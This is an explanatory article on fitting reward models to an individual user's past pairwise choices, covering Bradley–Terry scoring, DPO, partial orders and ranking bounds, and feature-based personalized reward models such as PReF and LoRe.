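# Personalizing language models from a user's past pairwise choices, and the limits of inferring one person's preference ordering

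## What does it mean to align a language model to one person?

Aligning a language model to one person means adjusting it so that its responses suit that person's preferences. Developers usually adjust a model to the pooled preferences of many people. One source of evidence about an individual's preferences is their past pairwise comparisons, in which they saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. Researchers try to use these comparisons to predict which of two new responses the same person would pick, and to steer the model toward responses of that kind.

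A prompt in one public dataset asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and says the choice depends on the individual's taste. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disagreement over length. They studied two datasets in which several annotators judged every pair, and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, while errors and garbled output played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreements therefore arose because people wanted different things, not because someone had made a mistake.

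Some differences between readers go deeper than how long they want a response to be. In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a Christian and a non-religious person who both ask what happens after death. The first hopes for scripture and the second for biology. But the necklace example is enough to show the mechanics. In that example, Ana is the reader who picks the long response and Marek is the one who picks the short response.

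### How comparisons become scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to rise with how much people prefer the response. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs from a language model that could already write summaries, adding a final layer that outputs a single value. Their annotators never supplied such a value, only picks. To get from picks to numbers one has to assume something about how people choose, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

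P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ, the logistic function, turns their difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

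Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and the training procedure minimizes its average over all comparisons. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. A tie costs 0.69, and a chosen response that trails by 2 costs 2.13. The correction is therefore strongest on the pairs that the model has most badly wrong.

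### Why one score cannot serve two opposed users

A global reward model learns from all users' comparisons without information about who made them. Suppose it receives Ana's pick and Marek's pick on the necklace pair, and let d be the long response's score minus the short one's. Ana's comparison has a loss of −log σ(d), and Marek's has a loss of −log σ(−d). The total loss is smallest at d = 0. Moving d up to 2 would cut Ana's loss by 0.57 but raise Marek's by 1.43. The fitted model therefore scores the two responses equally and predicts a 50% chance of either choice for both people, although their choices are quite predictable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with one user who likes formal responses and another who likes casual ones.

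In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that if the reward can take any value on any pair, the fitted probability for each pair equals the share of votes. They call this majority voting. When seven annotators in ten prefer the long response, the model predicts 70%, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The size of the gap still reflects the minority's share, but that information is lost when a system serves whichever response scores higher, so the other three annotators get the long one every time. Li and colleagues also prove that the pooled probability always lies further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's. If all ten annotators have firm preferences, 70% is 30 percentage points off for the seven and 70 points off for the three.

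Real reward models behave somewhat differently, because a neural network carries what it has learned about length from one pair to the next and so cannot fit every pair separately. *Diverging Preferences* found that trained reward models scored divisive pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label and not just the majority's. A global model may well favor one response strongly instead of scoring both about equally, which doesn't help Marek if it favors the one Ana prefers. In either case, the remedy is a personalized reward model, whose scores depend on the user. A later section explains how researchers fit one.

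### From a score to what the user reads

A score changes nothing for the user until some procedure acts on it. Stiennon and colleagues used fine-tuning, which alters the language model's own weights. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. They maximized the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

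In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model before fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from producing text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. This approach works well for a population, but applying it to individuals would require a separate round of training for each user. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider this computationally infeasible at scale.

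Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model's weights. The model writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. With a personalized reward model, Ana could see the longest of eight drafts about necklaces, and Marek could see the shortest of the same eight. The model must write N responses for every one the user reads, and Rezk and colleagues judge the delay too long for personalized text generation. The method also cannot return a response that was not among the N drafts.

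Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the model is still writing. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the procedure takes the k most probable next tokens and selects the token v with the highest value of

log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r(v | x, text so far)

where λ sets how much the reward counts against the model's ordinary fluency. One language model can then serve everybody, with only r changing from user to user. The weak point is that people compared finished responses, whereas decoding needs a score for half a sentence. Rezk and colleagues count this mismatch among the known sources of error.

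*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a route that needs no separate reward model. It starts from the penalized objective above. For any reward r, the language model that maximizes that objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

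The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss written entirely in the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

Training on comparisons with this loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. The method still has the averaging problem because it uses the Bradley–Terry model, and the proof by Li and colleagues covers this case too.

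Commercial assistants mostly personalize by other means, such as storing notes about the user. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new memory system in June 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that it tailors responses to what it has stored about a user and updates those memories over time. TechNews' *OpenAI ChatGPT 終於記得用戶更多事情* (2026) lists following users' preferences among the aims of the update. Late in the year, Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* described Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code as taking notes on users' preferences and feedback. The article also described a new company, First Person Labs, as betting that personalization can go further. None of these accounts mentions a reward model fitted to a single user's comparisons. Companies do not publish everything they do with the choices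 they log, but for now learning from comparisons seems to be largely a research method.

### The problem stated formally

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the personalized reward as r(x, y, u), a function of the prompt, the response and the user. The goal is a language model π_u for each user u that earns the highest expected reward over the prompts that come in:

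π_u* = argmax E[r(x, y, u)], with y drawn from π_u(·|x, u)

Researchers can't observe r(x, y, u) directly, so they use a log of records (u, x, y⁺, y⁻), each recording that user u, given prompt x, chose y⁺ over y⁻. They divide the users in this log into training users and new users. A method first learns what people's preferences have in common, using only the training users' comparisons. It then gets a few comparisons from each new user, from which it has to work out what is particular to that person. The researchers hold back the rest of that person's comparisons to test the method.

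The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also reports accuracy on held-out pairs from training users, which is an easier task because the method has already learned from those users' other choices. Accuracy is a coarse measure because it depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. The test pairs also come from the same collection as the training pairs, so high accuracy is evidence only about pairs of that sort. Accuracy also doesn't show how much a handful of choices reveals about the person's ranking of everything else. At best, the choices give a partial order (a consistent ranking that leaves some pairs unranked), which is the subject of the next section.

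### The data: PRISM and TL;DR

Two nearly opposite datasets recur in this research. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts and were asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two touching on their values and two on a controversial subject. In the first turn, up to four models responded, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn for the participant to rate. Researchers convert these ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one.

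The TL;DR data come from Stiennon and colleagues, who collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. A small group of paid annotators did the work, so some of them left records thousands of comparisons long. How many comparisons a method gets to see depends heavily on how a team cuts the data:

| Data and team | Training users | Comparisons per training user | New users | Comparisons per new user |
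|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | 1,232 | 22.1 | 139 | 14.5 |
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 643 | 3.84 | 643 | 3.87 |
| TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues | 10 | 2,097 | 31 | 100 |
| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 20 | 100 or 150 | 20 | 50 |

The figures for Bose and colleagues leave out the comparisons they kept for testing. They also seem to have drawn about one comparison from each PRISM conversation, which would explain most of the gap between the first two rows.

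PRISM has the more realistic users, but it is hard to use for studying disagreement. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them almost never judged the same pair of responses. Ana and Marek's situation therefore hardly arises, and a difference in taste is hard to separate from a difference in what people asked about. The responses were also rather alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some users would like a religious response and others a secular one. If every response on offer is secular, it is impossible to tell from users' choices who wanted a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn from PRISM's responses where people stand on two broad dimensions of values, one of which runs from traditional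 to secular. To address this, they collected 233,319 new comparisons between responses that they had prompted a model to make diverse.

TL;DR has many comparisons per annotator, but Stiennon and colleagues trained the annotators to judge alike and monitored their agreement. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This makes sense for building one good summarizer, but it removes much of the individual variation that personalization research would study. Li and colleagues got around this by replacing the labels of the ten annotators with the most comparisons, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their own TL;DR split as binary and stylistic, which fits relabelled data of this kind better than the original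 judgments of quality. If their split does use such labels, success on it means recovering one simple rule per person from 100 or more examples. In PRISM, each user makes at most a couple of dozen choices, nearly all on different questions, and nobody set a rule for those choices in advance.

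## How much of a person's ordering do past comparisons settle?

Suppose Ana has judged five responses to one prompt, labeled a to e. She chose a over b, b over c, and d over e. If her choices follow a fixed ranking, she would also choose a over c, although she never compared them directly. The transitive closure of her choices consists of her three comparisons and every comparison that follows from them by chaining. Here, chaining adds only a over c, so four of the ten possible pairs are settled and six remain open.

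A consistent ranking that leaves some pairs open is a partial order. Two rules define it. If x ranks above y, then y does not rank above x, and if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. Kozma and Tan (2026), in *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems*, note that partial orders often describe a sorting procedure partway through, when it has ordered only some pairs. A user's log is similar to an unfinished sort because it, too, orders only some pairs.

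A linear extension is a complete ranking that agrees with everything in the partial order. Five responses have 5! = 120 complete rankings, and ten of them agree with Ana's choices. Each of the ten must keep a, b and c in that order and d and e in that order, so they differ only in which two of the five places go to d and e. Her favorite must be a or d, because she chose another response over each of the other three.

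If Ana also chooses a over d, chaining adds a over e, which brings the settled pairs to six. Response a must then come first, and the other four can be arranged in six ways, half of which put b above d. If she had chosen d over a instead, seven pairs would be settled and four rankings would remain, so how much a comparison settles depends partly on the answer. This assumes that Ana never contradicts herself, and a later section covers people who do.

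### Probabilities for the open pairs

Counting linear extensions gives a probability for each open pair. The formula appears in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (2026):

P(x above y) = e(P + xy) / e(P)

Here P is the partial order, e(P) is the number of its linear extensions, and P + xy is the partial order after adding x over y and everything that follows by chaining. After Ana's first three choices, adding a over d leaves six rankings of the ten, so the probability of a over d is 60%. The same calculation covers the other open pairs:

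| Pair | After three comparisons | After a over d as well |
|---|---|---|
| a above d | 60% | settled |
| a above e | 90% | settled |
| b above d | 30% | 50% |
| b above e | 70% | 83% |
| c above d | 10% | 17% |
| c above e | 40% | 50% |

These percentages depend on the assumption that all the remaining rankings are equally likely, which Ana's choices do not establish. The partial order alone leaves the pairs undecided. The assumption is reasonable if nothing distinguishes the responses beforehand, as when their scores are drawn independently from the same distribution. Every ranking then starts out equally likely, and each choice rules some of them out.

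But anyone who has read the responses can tell them apart. Suppose d is 400 words long, e is 300, a is 200, b is 100 and c is 50. Ana picked the longer response all three times. If she is choosing by length, her full ranking is d, e, a, b, c, which puts e above a. The count gives that outcome a probability of only 10% because it doesn't take length into account.

Exact counting is also slow for large orders. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. The fastest general algorithm that Kozma and Tan cite takes time that grows as 1.791^n for n responses, or more than 10^25 steps for 100 responses. Random sampling can estimate the probabilities without an exact count. The method starts from any linear extension, picks two positions at random, and works through the ranking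 from one to the other, swapping each pair of neighbors unless the partial order fixes their order. Wang (2026), in *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions*, proves that after a number of such passes proportional to n log n, the result is close to a uniform draw from all linear extensions. A few thousand draws are enough to estimate the probability for any open pair to within a percentage point or two.

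It is easier to tell whether a pair is open, since a short program can search for a chain of past comparisons linking the two items. Language models have found even this hard. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models from 2025 a set of stated comparisons and asked whether one item was preferred to another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give a definite answer where no chain existed, for example by counting how many other items each one had beaten. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call a pair open when a chain settled it. Stronger models have come out since.

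### How many comparisons a complete ranking takes

Each comparison has two possible answers, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining rankings possible. A method guaranteed to find the right ranking among the n! possible rankings of n responses therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Binary insertion comes close to this minimum. It compares each new response with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the half it belongs in, and so on until it finds the response's place.

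| Responses | Pairs | Minimum to be sure | Binary insertion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 |

A lucky run can finish sooner. Nine comparisons complete a ranking of ten if each happens to involve two neighbors.

Reaching the minimum requires every question to split the remaining rankings about evenly, and some partial orders don't allow that. With three responses and the single comparison a over b, three rankings remain, and the best question about c splits them two to one. A conjecture from the 1960s, still open, holds that every unfinished order has a pair that splits the remaining rankings at least that evenly, with each answer leaving between 1/3 and 2/3 of them. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, proved that some pair always splits them slightly more evenly than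 27.6% to 72.4%, the first general improvement in more than 30 years. A questioner who could always find such a pair would need at most a little over 2 log2(N) questions, where N is the number of remaining rankings. More even splits are available early in the process, because Aires has also proved that the best split approaches one half as the largest group of responses with no known order between any two of them grows.

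Ordinary use does not produce well-chosen questions. Suppose instead that the pairs in Ana's log are a random selection. Two neighbors in her ranking have no response between them, so no chain can link them, and only a direct comparison can put them in order. A ranking of ten has nine neighboring pairs among its 45, and the log settles the whole ranking exactly when it contains all nine. For 36 random pairs, the probability of that is

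C(36, 9) / C(45, 9) ≈ 0.11

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. So a log with 80% of all possible comparisons still has only about one chance in nine of completing the ranking. Even 44 of the 45 fall short one time in five.

Most uses don't require a complete ranking, though. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) examines how to find the best k of n items when answers are noisy. With typically spaced scores, finding exactly the right items takes on the order of n² comparisons if one can choose each pair based on earlier answers, or n³ if one has to fix the pairs in advance. Finding the top tenth, when a tenth of the selection may be wrong, takes roughly 100n. For 10,000 items, that is a hundredth of the n² figure, but it also assumes that someone chooses the pairs as the answers come in.

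### When preferences follow distance

Ruling out most rankings before asking anything reduces the number of comparisons needed even more. Suppose Marek cares only about length and prefers whichever response is closer to his ideal length. If he chooses the 53-word necklace response over the 356-word one, his ideal is below their midpoint of 204.5 words. Ten responses of different lengths have 45 midpoints, which divide the scale into at most 46 intervals. Everyone whose ideal falls in the same interval has the same ranking, so at most 46 of the 3,628,800 rankings are possible. Six comparisons are enough to find Marek's by repeated halving.

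Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, count the possible rankings when the items and the person are points in a space of d dimensions and the person prefers the nearer of two items. They assume that the items' positions are known and the person's is unknown. The number of possible rankings of n items then grows like n^(2d) instead of n!. In a plane, their formula gives 916 possible rankings for ten items and about 12 million for a hundred, which lowers the minimum number of comparisons needed to determine a ranking of a hundred items from 525 to 24.

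Their procedure takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the items' positions and the earlier answers do not already imply the answer. For n items in d dimensions, it needs on average at most a constant multiple of d log n comparisons, assuming that all possible rankings are equally likely and every answer is correct. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, it never asked more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the items can require at least n − 1 questions.

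Most of the benefit disappears when the pairs are random. A log determines Marek's ranking only if it contains the two comparisons whose midpoints lie just below and just above his ideal (or the single nearest one, if his ideal lies beyond all the midpoints). Thirty-six random pairs out of 45 have a 64% chance of including both, whereas six deliberately chosen pairs would have been enough. Jamieson and Nowak show that, in general, one needs almost all the pairs to be confident of the ranking when they are selected at random.

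The distance assumption is also only approximately true of real judgments. Jamieson and Nowak tested an error-tolerant version of their procedure on people's ratings of how alike 100 audio signals sounded. With a two-dimensional map of the signals, the procedure used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of the pairs wrong. But the map alone, fitted to all the ratings, got 23% wrong, so most of the error came from the map's poor fit to the judgments rather than from the comparisons the procedure skipped.

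Assuming the Bradley–Terry model alone saves very few comparisons. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) shows that, as long as no choice is close to certain, the assumption reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The saving is small because the model connects scores to choices but lets each item's score take any value. Known positions are more useful because they connect the items to one another.

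### Borrowing from other people's rankings

Other people's rankings can also supply structure. The Mallows model, from 1957, assumes that individual rankings scatter around a consensus:

P(r) ∝ exp(−(α/n) · d(r, ρ))

Here r is one person's ranking of n items, ρ is the consensus ranking, and d is a distance between the two, such as the number of pairs they put in opposite order. The parameter α sets how closely people's rankings follow the consensus. At α = 0 every ranking is equally likely, as in the simple count.

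*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) fits this model to the transitive closure of each person's pairwise comparisons. The method alternates many times between two steps. It draws a random complete ranking for each person, consistent with that person's closure and favoring rankings near the current consensus estimate, and then re-estimates the consensus and α from everyone's rankings. The share of a person's drawn rankings that put x above y estimates the probability that this person prefers x to y. Every drawn ranking must agree with the person's own choices, so the consensus only changes the probabilities of the rankings those choices allow.

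Ana's first three choices show how much difference this can make. Suppose the consensus is d, e, a, b, c, and that a ranking's weight is halved for each pair it orders differently from the consensus. The probability of the consensus ranking rises from 10% in the simple count to 41%. The probability that she prefers a to e drops from 90% to 59%, although she has made no further choices.

In *Nonparametric Preference Completion*, Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018) fill in a user's missing preferences by finding others who ordered shared pairs the same way and taking a majority vote among them. The method requires people who have judged the same items, and it assumes that each person's choices are consistent. They prove that two people's scores can be arbitrarily close and still rank almost every pair in opposite orders. For instance, one person's scores might rise by 0.01 from the shortest response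 to the longest while another's fall by 0.01. To guarantee that the vote works, they have to assume that people see a real difference between most pairs of items, and that people whose tastes differ disagree on a minimum share of pairs.

### Comparisons that share no response

Comparisons in a language model's logs can seldom be chained, because two comparisons rarely share a response. Most concern different prompts, and the model writes new responses each time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model on average. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response takes at least on the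 order of N log N.

Suppose Ana's log holds m comparisons between 2m different responses. The transitive closure adds nothing to them. Each comparison rules out half of the (2m)! rankings, which leaves

(2m)! / 2^m

With m = 20, there are 40 responses and 780 pairs, and the log settles 20 of those pairs, or 2.6%. Identifying one full ranking of the 40 responses would have taken at least 160 comparisons from the start, and would still take at least 140 more. Each logged comparison cuts the number of possible rankings exactly in half, which is ideal by counting alone. But the log doesn't help predict a choice between two new responses, because each ranks above the other in 50% of the remaining rankings.

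A ranking of all 40 responses may not be meaningful, because it would compare responses on unrelated topics, such as advice about necklaces and advice about a bad back. Without that ranking, the log contains only 20 separate pairs, and the user's choices already settle the order within each pair.

Chaining is possible when a person judges several responses to one prompt. PRISM's opening turns have up to four responses, and rating all four can settle six pairs. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) introduces a training method for such data that accepts partial orders with ties and uses their chains. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) presents a related method that uses the probability of a whole partial order over the responses to a prompt. When that order consists of a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so it offers no advantage for a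 log with one comparison per prompt. A complete ranking of the responses to one prompt still does not settle any pair for the next prompt.

Any prediction about a new pair therefore requires an assumption, usually that a response's score depends on measurable features it shares with other responses. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to the 1970s, when Springall extended the Bradley–Terry model by making each score a weighted sum of known features. Sports analysts use the same approach to rate a team that has yet to play, based on features such as its line-up or funding. For language models, the features are usually embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Sun and colleagues point out that once scores depend on features, the two responses in a comparison need not answer the same prompt, and they argue that comparing responses across prompts could make training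 more effective.

If length is the only feature and Marek has one ideal length for all prompts, his necklace choice also settles some pairs of responses to other prompts. His ideal is below 204.5 words, so he would pick a 300-word response over a 400-word one on any topic. But the short necklace response also included a statement that the choice depends on the individual's taste. If he picked it for that reason, the prediction about length has no basis, and we can't tell from this one comparison which explanation is right.

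### Pairs on which a person has no preference

So far, an open pair has meant that Ana has a preference the log doesn't record, but she may also have no preference between the two options. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone, 2025) defines the possibilities using weak preference, which can be read as "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The person is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and the options are incomparable for that person if neither is.

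Suppose Marek asks for a eulogy for his uncle, gets one funny draft and one solemn one, and can't say that either is better. Philosophers use the small-improvement test for such cases. Someone fixes a clumsy sentence in the funny draft, and Marek prefers the new version to the old. If he had been indifferent between the two original drafts, he should now prefer the improved funny draft to the solemn one. If he still can't choose, he doesn't seem to have been indifferent, and the drafts look incomparable.

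The test is not conclusive, because Marek may not notice small differences. Suppose the funny draft is at 0 on some scale, the solemn one at 0.6 and the improved funny one at 1.2, and he notices only gaps larger than 1. He would prefer the improved draft to the original but could not choose between the solemn draft and either funny one, even though all three are on a single scale.

If the interface shows Marek two drafts and requires a choice, and he picks the funny one, the log is the same whether he prefers it, is indifferent, or finds the two incomparable. Showing him the pair many times helps only in part. A roughly even split would be evidence against a firm preference, but indifference and incomparability can both produce one. If he has a habit for such cases, such as always picking the funnier draft, the log will look exactly as it would if he had a firm preference.

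Much of the theory, like the interface, requires a preference in every comparison. Jamieson and Nowak do not allow ties, both papers by Heckel and colleagues require every comparison to have a winner, and Vitelli and colleagues replace each tie with a random preference. A rating slider like PRISM's can record a tie but not incomparability, since any two numbers are comparable.

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that a person can compare any two options. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann showed that a utility function can still exist without that assumption. It gives x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. A reward model's scores call for the same caution, because the model gives each eulogy a number and so almost always ranks one above the other, even if Marek has no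 preference between them.

A system could also rely only on the preferences that the partial order settles. Ciaccia and colleagues study database queries that return every item to which no other item is strictly preferred. After Ana's first three choices, such a query would return both a and d.

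## How is a reward model fitted to one user?

To predict a choice between two new responses, most personalized reward models score each one with a weighted sum of its features:

r_u(x, y) = ⟨λ_u, φ(x, y)⟩ = λ_u1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_uJ · φ_J(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of J numbers that describe response y to prompt x. These shared features don't depend on the user. The user weights λ_u are another J numbers, specific to user u. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The formula assumes that everyone reacts to the same properties of a response, and that people differ only in how much each property matters to them and whether they like or dislike it.

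Three teams published this design in 2025 under different names. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues use the term "reward features" in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Bose and colleagues, who call their method LoRe, use "reward bases" for the same thing.

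### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and Marek has made two choices on unrelated prompts. In one, the response he chose was a unit briefer than the other and a unit less warm, so the chosen-minus-rejected difference is (1, −1). In the other, it was a unit briefer and a unit warmer, a difference of (1, 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of both choices together is

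σ(λ_1 − λ_2) · σ(λ_1 + λ_2)

where λ_1 is his weight on brevity and λ_2 his weight on warmth. Raising λ_1 always makes this probability larger, so on the choices alone the best weight would be infinite. A prior prevents that. It states how plausible each weight is before Marek has chosen anything, and a common option is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The best fit then minimizes

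−log σ(λ_1 − λ_2) − log σ(λ_1 + λ_2) + (λ_1² + λ_2²)/2

The two choices have equal and opposite effects on the warmth weight, so λ_2 = 0. The brevity weight has to satisfy λ_1 = 2σ(−λ_1), which gives about 0.67. If one response in a new pair is a unit briefer and equally warm, the model predicts a 66% chance that Marek picks it. If one is a unit warmer and equally brief, the predicted chance that Marek picks it is 50%.

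Marek may like warm responses a good deal or dislike them, even though the prediction is 50%. The curvature of the function at its minimum gives each weight a standard deviation of roughly 0.83, only slightly below the prior's 1. If he had made each of the two choices ten times, the brevity weight would be 2.1 and the prediction for the briefer response would be 89%.

The features make the prediction possible, since chaining would have yielded nothing from these two comparisons. Fitting the model also takes little computation, because with the features fixed it is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single minimum that any standard routine will find.

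### Where the shared features come from

Real systems learn their features from data instead of starting with named ones such as brevity and warmth. Developers usually replace a language model's final layer, which would output one score, with a layer that outputs J numbers, which are the features. Training then adjusts this network and every training user's weights together to make the logged choices as probable as possible.

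Learning the features and the weights together is awkward because only their product affects the predictions. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, as does mixing the features together and adjusting the weights to match. A learned feature therefore may not correspond to anything a person could name. The loss also has many local minima, and different training runs can end in different ones.

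Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a good starting point. They arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table by the product of two thin ones. The two thin tables give the initial user weights and the initial feature differences. They then train as usual, with a penalty on large user weights. When they left out either the starting point or the penalty, the results varied more from run to run.

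The method needs several people to have judged the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do. The researchers therefore added simulated judgments from language models, about 50 per prompt, for their PRISM experiments. They also used a dataset of simulated users, each assigned two traits, such as a preference for concise responses. On this dataset, they asked GPT-4 to describe the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each learned dimension. Some of its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits assigned to the simulated users.

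LoRe does not require different people to judge the same pairs. In its experiments, Bose and colleagues took an existing reward model, kept the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response just before its final score, and learned a single matrix that condenses them into a few features. Similar responses already have similar numbers, so what the matrix learns from one person's pairs also applies to pairs that someone else judged.

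The training data must also identify who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated people defined by 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length and its number of adverbs. Each person liked or disliked each property, which allows 2^13 = 8,192 different people. The researchers relabeled about 60,000 training pairs with simulated people's choices, without giving the model the 13 properties. Given ten choices from each of 500 new people, the model predicted around 70% of their other choices correctly. Keeping the features of a global reward model and fitting only its final layer to each person did no better than using the global model unchanged.

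That result makes sense, because fitting a global model to Ana and Marek's opposite picks does little to preserve information about length, the property on which they differ. Barreto and colleagues also prove an error bound that shrinks toward zero as the number of training users grows, but not if the same few people make more choices.

The number of features is a compromise, since each one adds a weight to estimate from a new user's few choices. With 40 choices per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six features. Barreto and colleagues got their most stable results with 32 or more, but warn that with too many features the model can become a separate reward model for each training user.

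### Fitting a new user's weights

When a new user arrives, all three methods freeze the features and fit only the weights. PReF fits them as in the example with Marek, but also selects which pairs to show the user. LoRe requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. With Marek's two choices, that rule gives weights of exactly (1, 0) and a 73% predicted probability that he chooses the briefer response.

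LoRe's rule lowers the risk of extreme weights, but it also assumes that each person is a mixture of a few types, with no negative weights. In PReF, Ana, who likes long responses, could have a weight of −1 on brevity. LoRe can represent her preference only if training has produced a feature that rewards length.

These methods show clear gains in tests run by the teams that developed them. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers each compare 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices determined the person's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default response and a version of it personalized with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. But the test compared the personalized responses only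 with unpersonalized ones, so part of the advantage could come from rewriting that would have pleased most readers.

Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and simulated each user with a random weighting of the ten scores. With nine comparisons per new user, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of choices in the most varied population, compared with 86.4% for a global reward model. These simulated users, like those of Barreto and colleagues, choose by weighted sums, exactly as LoRe assumes. Such tests show that the fitting procedure can recover the weights when people choose this way, but not whether real people do. For the real annotators of TL;DR, with 100 comparisons per training user, LoRe's accuracy for new users was 66.2% and the global model's was 60.0%.

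### Starting from a typical user

Marek's prior was centered on zero, so before his first choice the model would have predicted 50% for every pair. That is a poor starting point if most people like warm responses. A global reward model would be a better one because it reflects common tastes.

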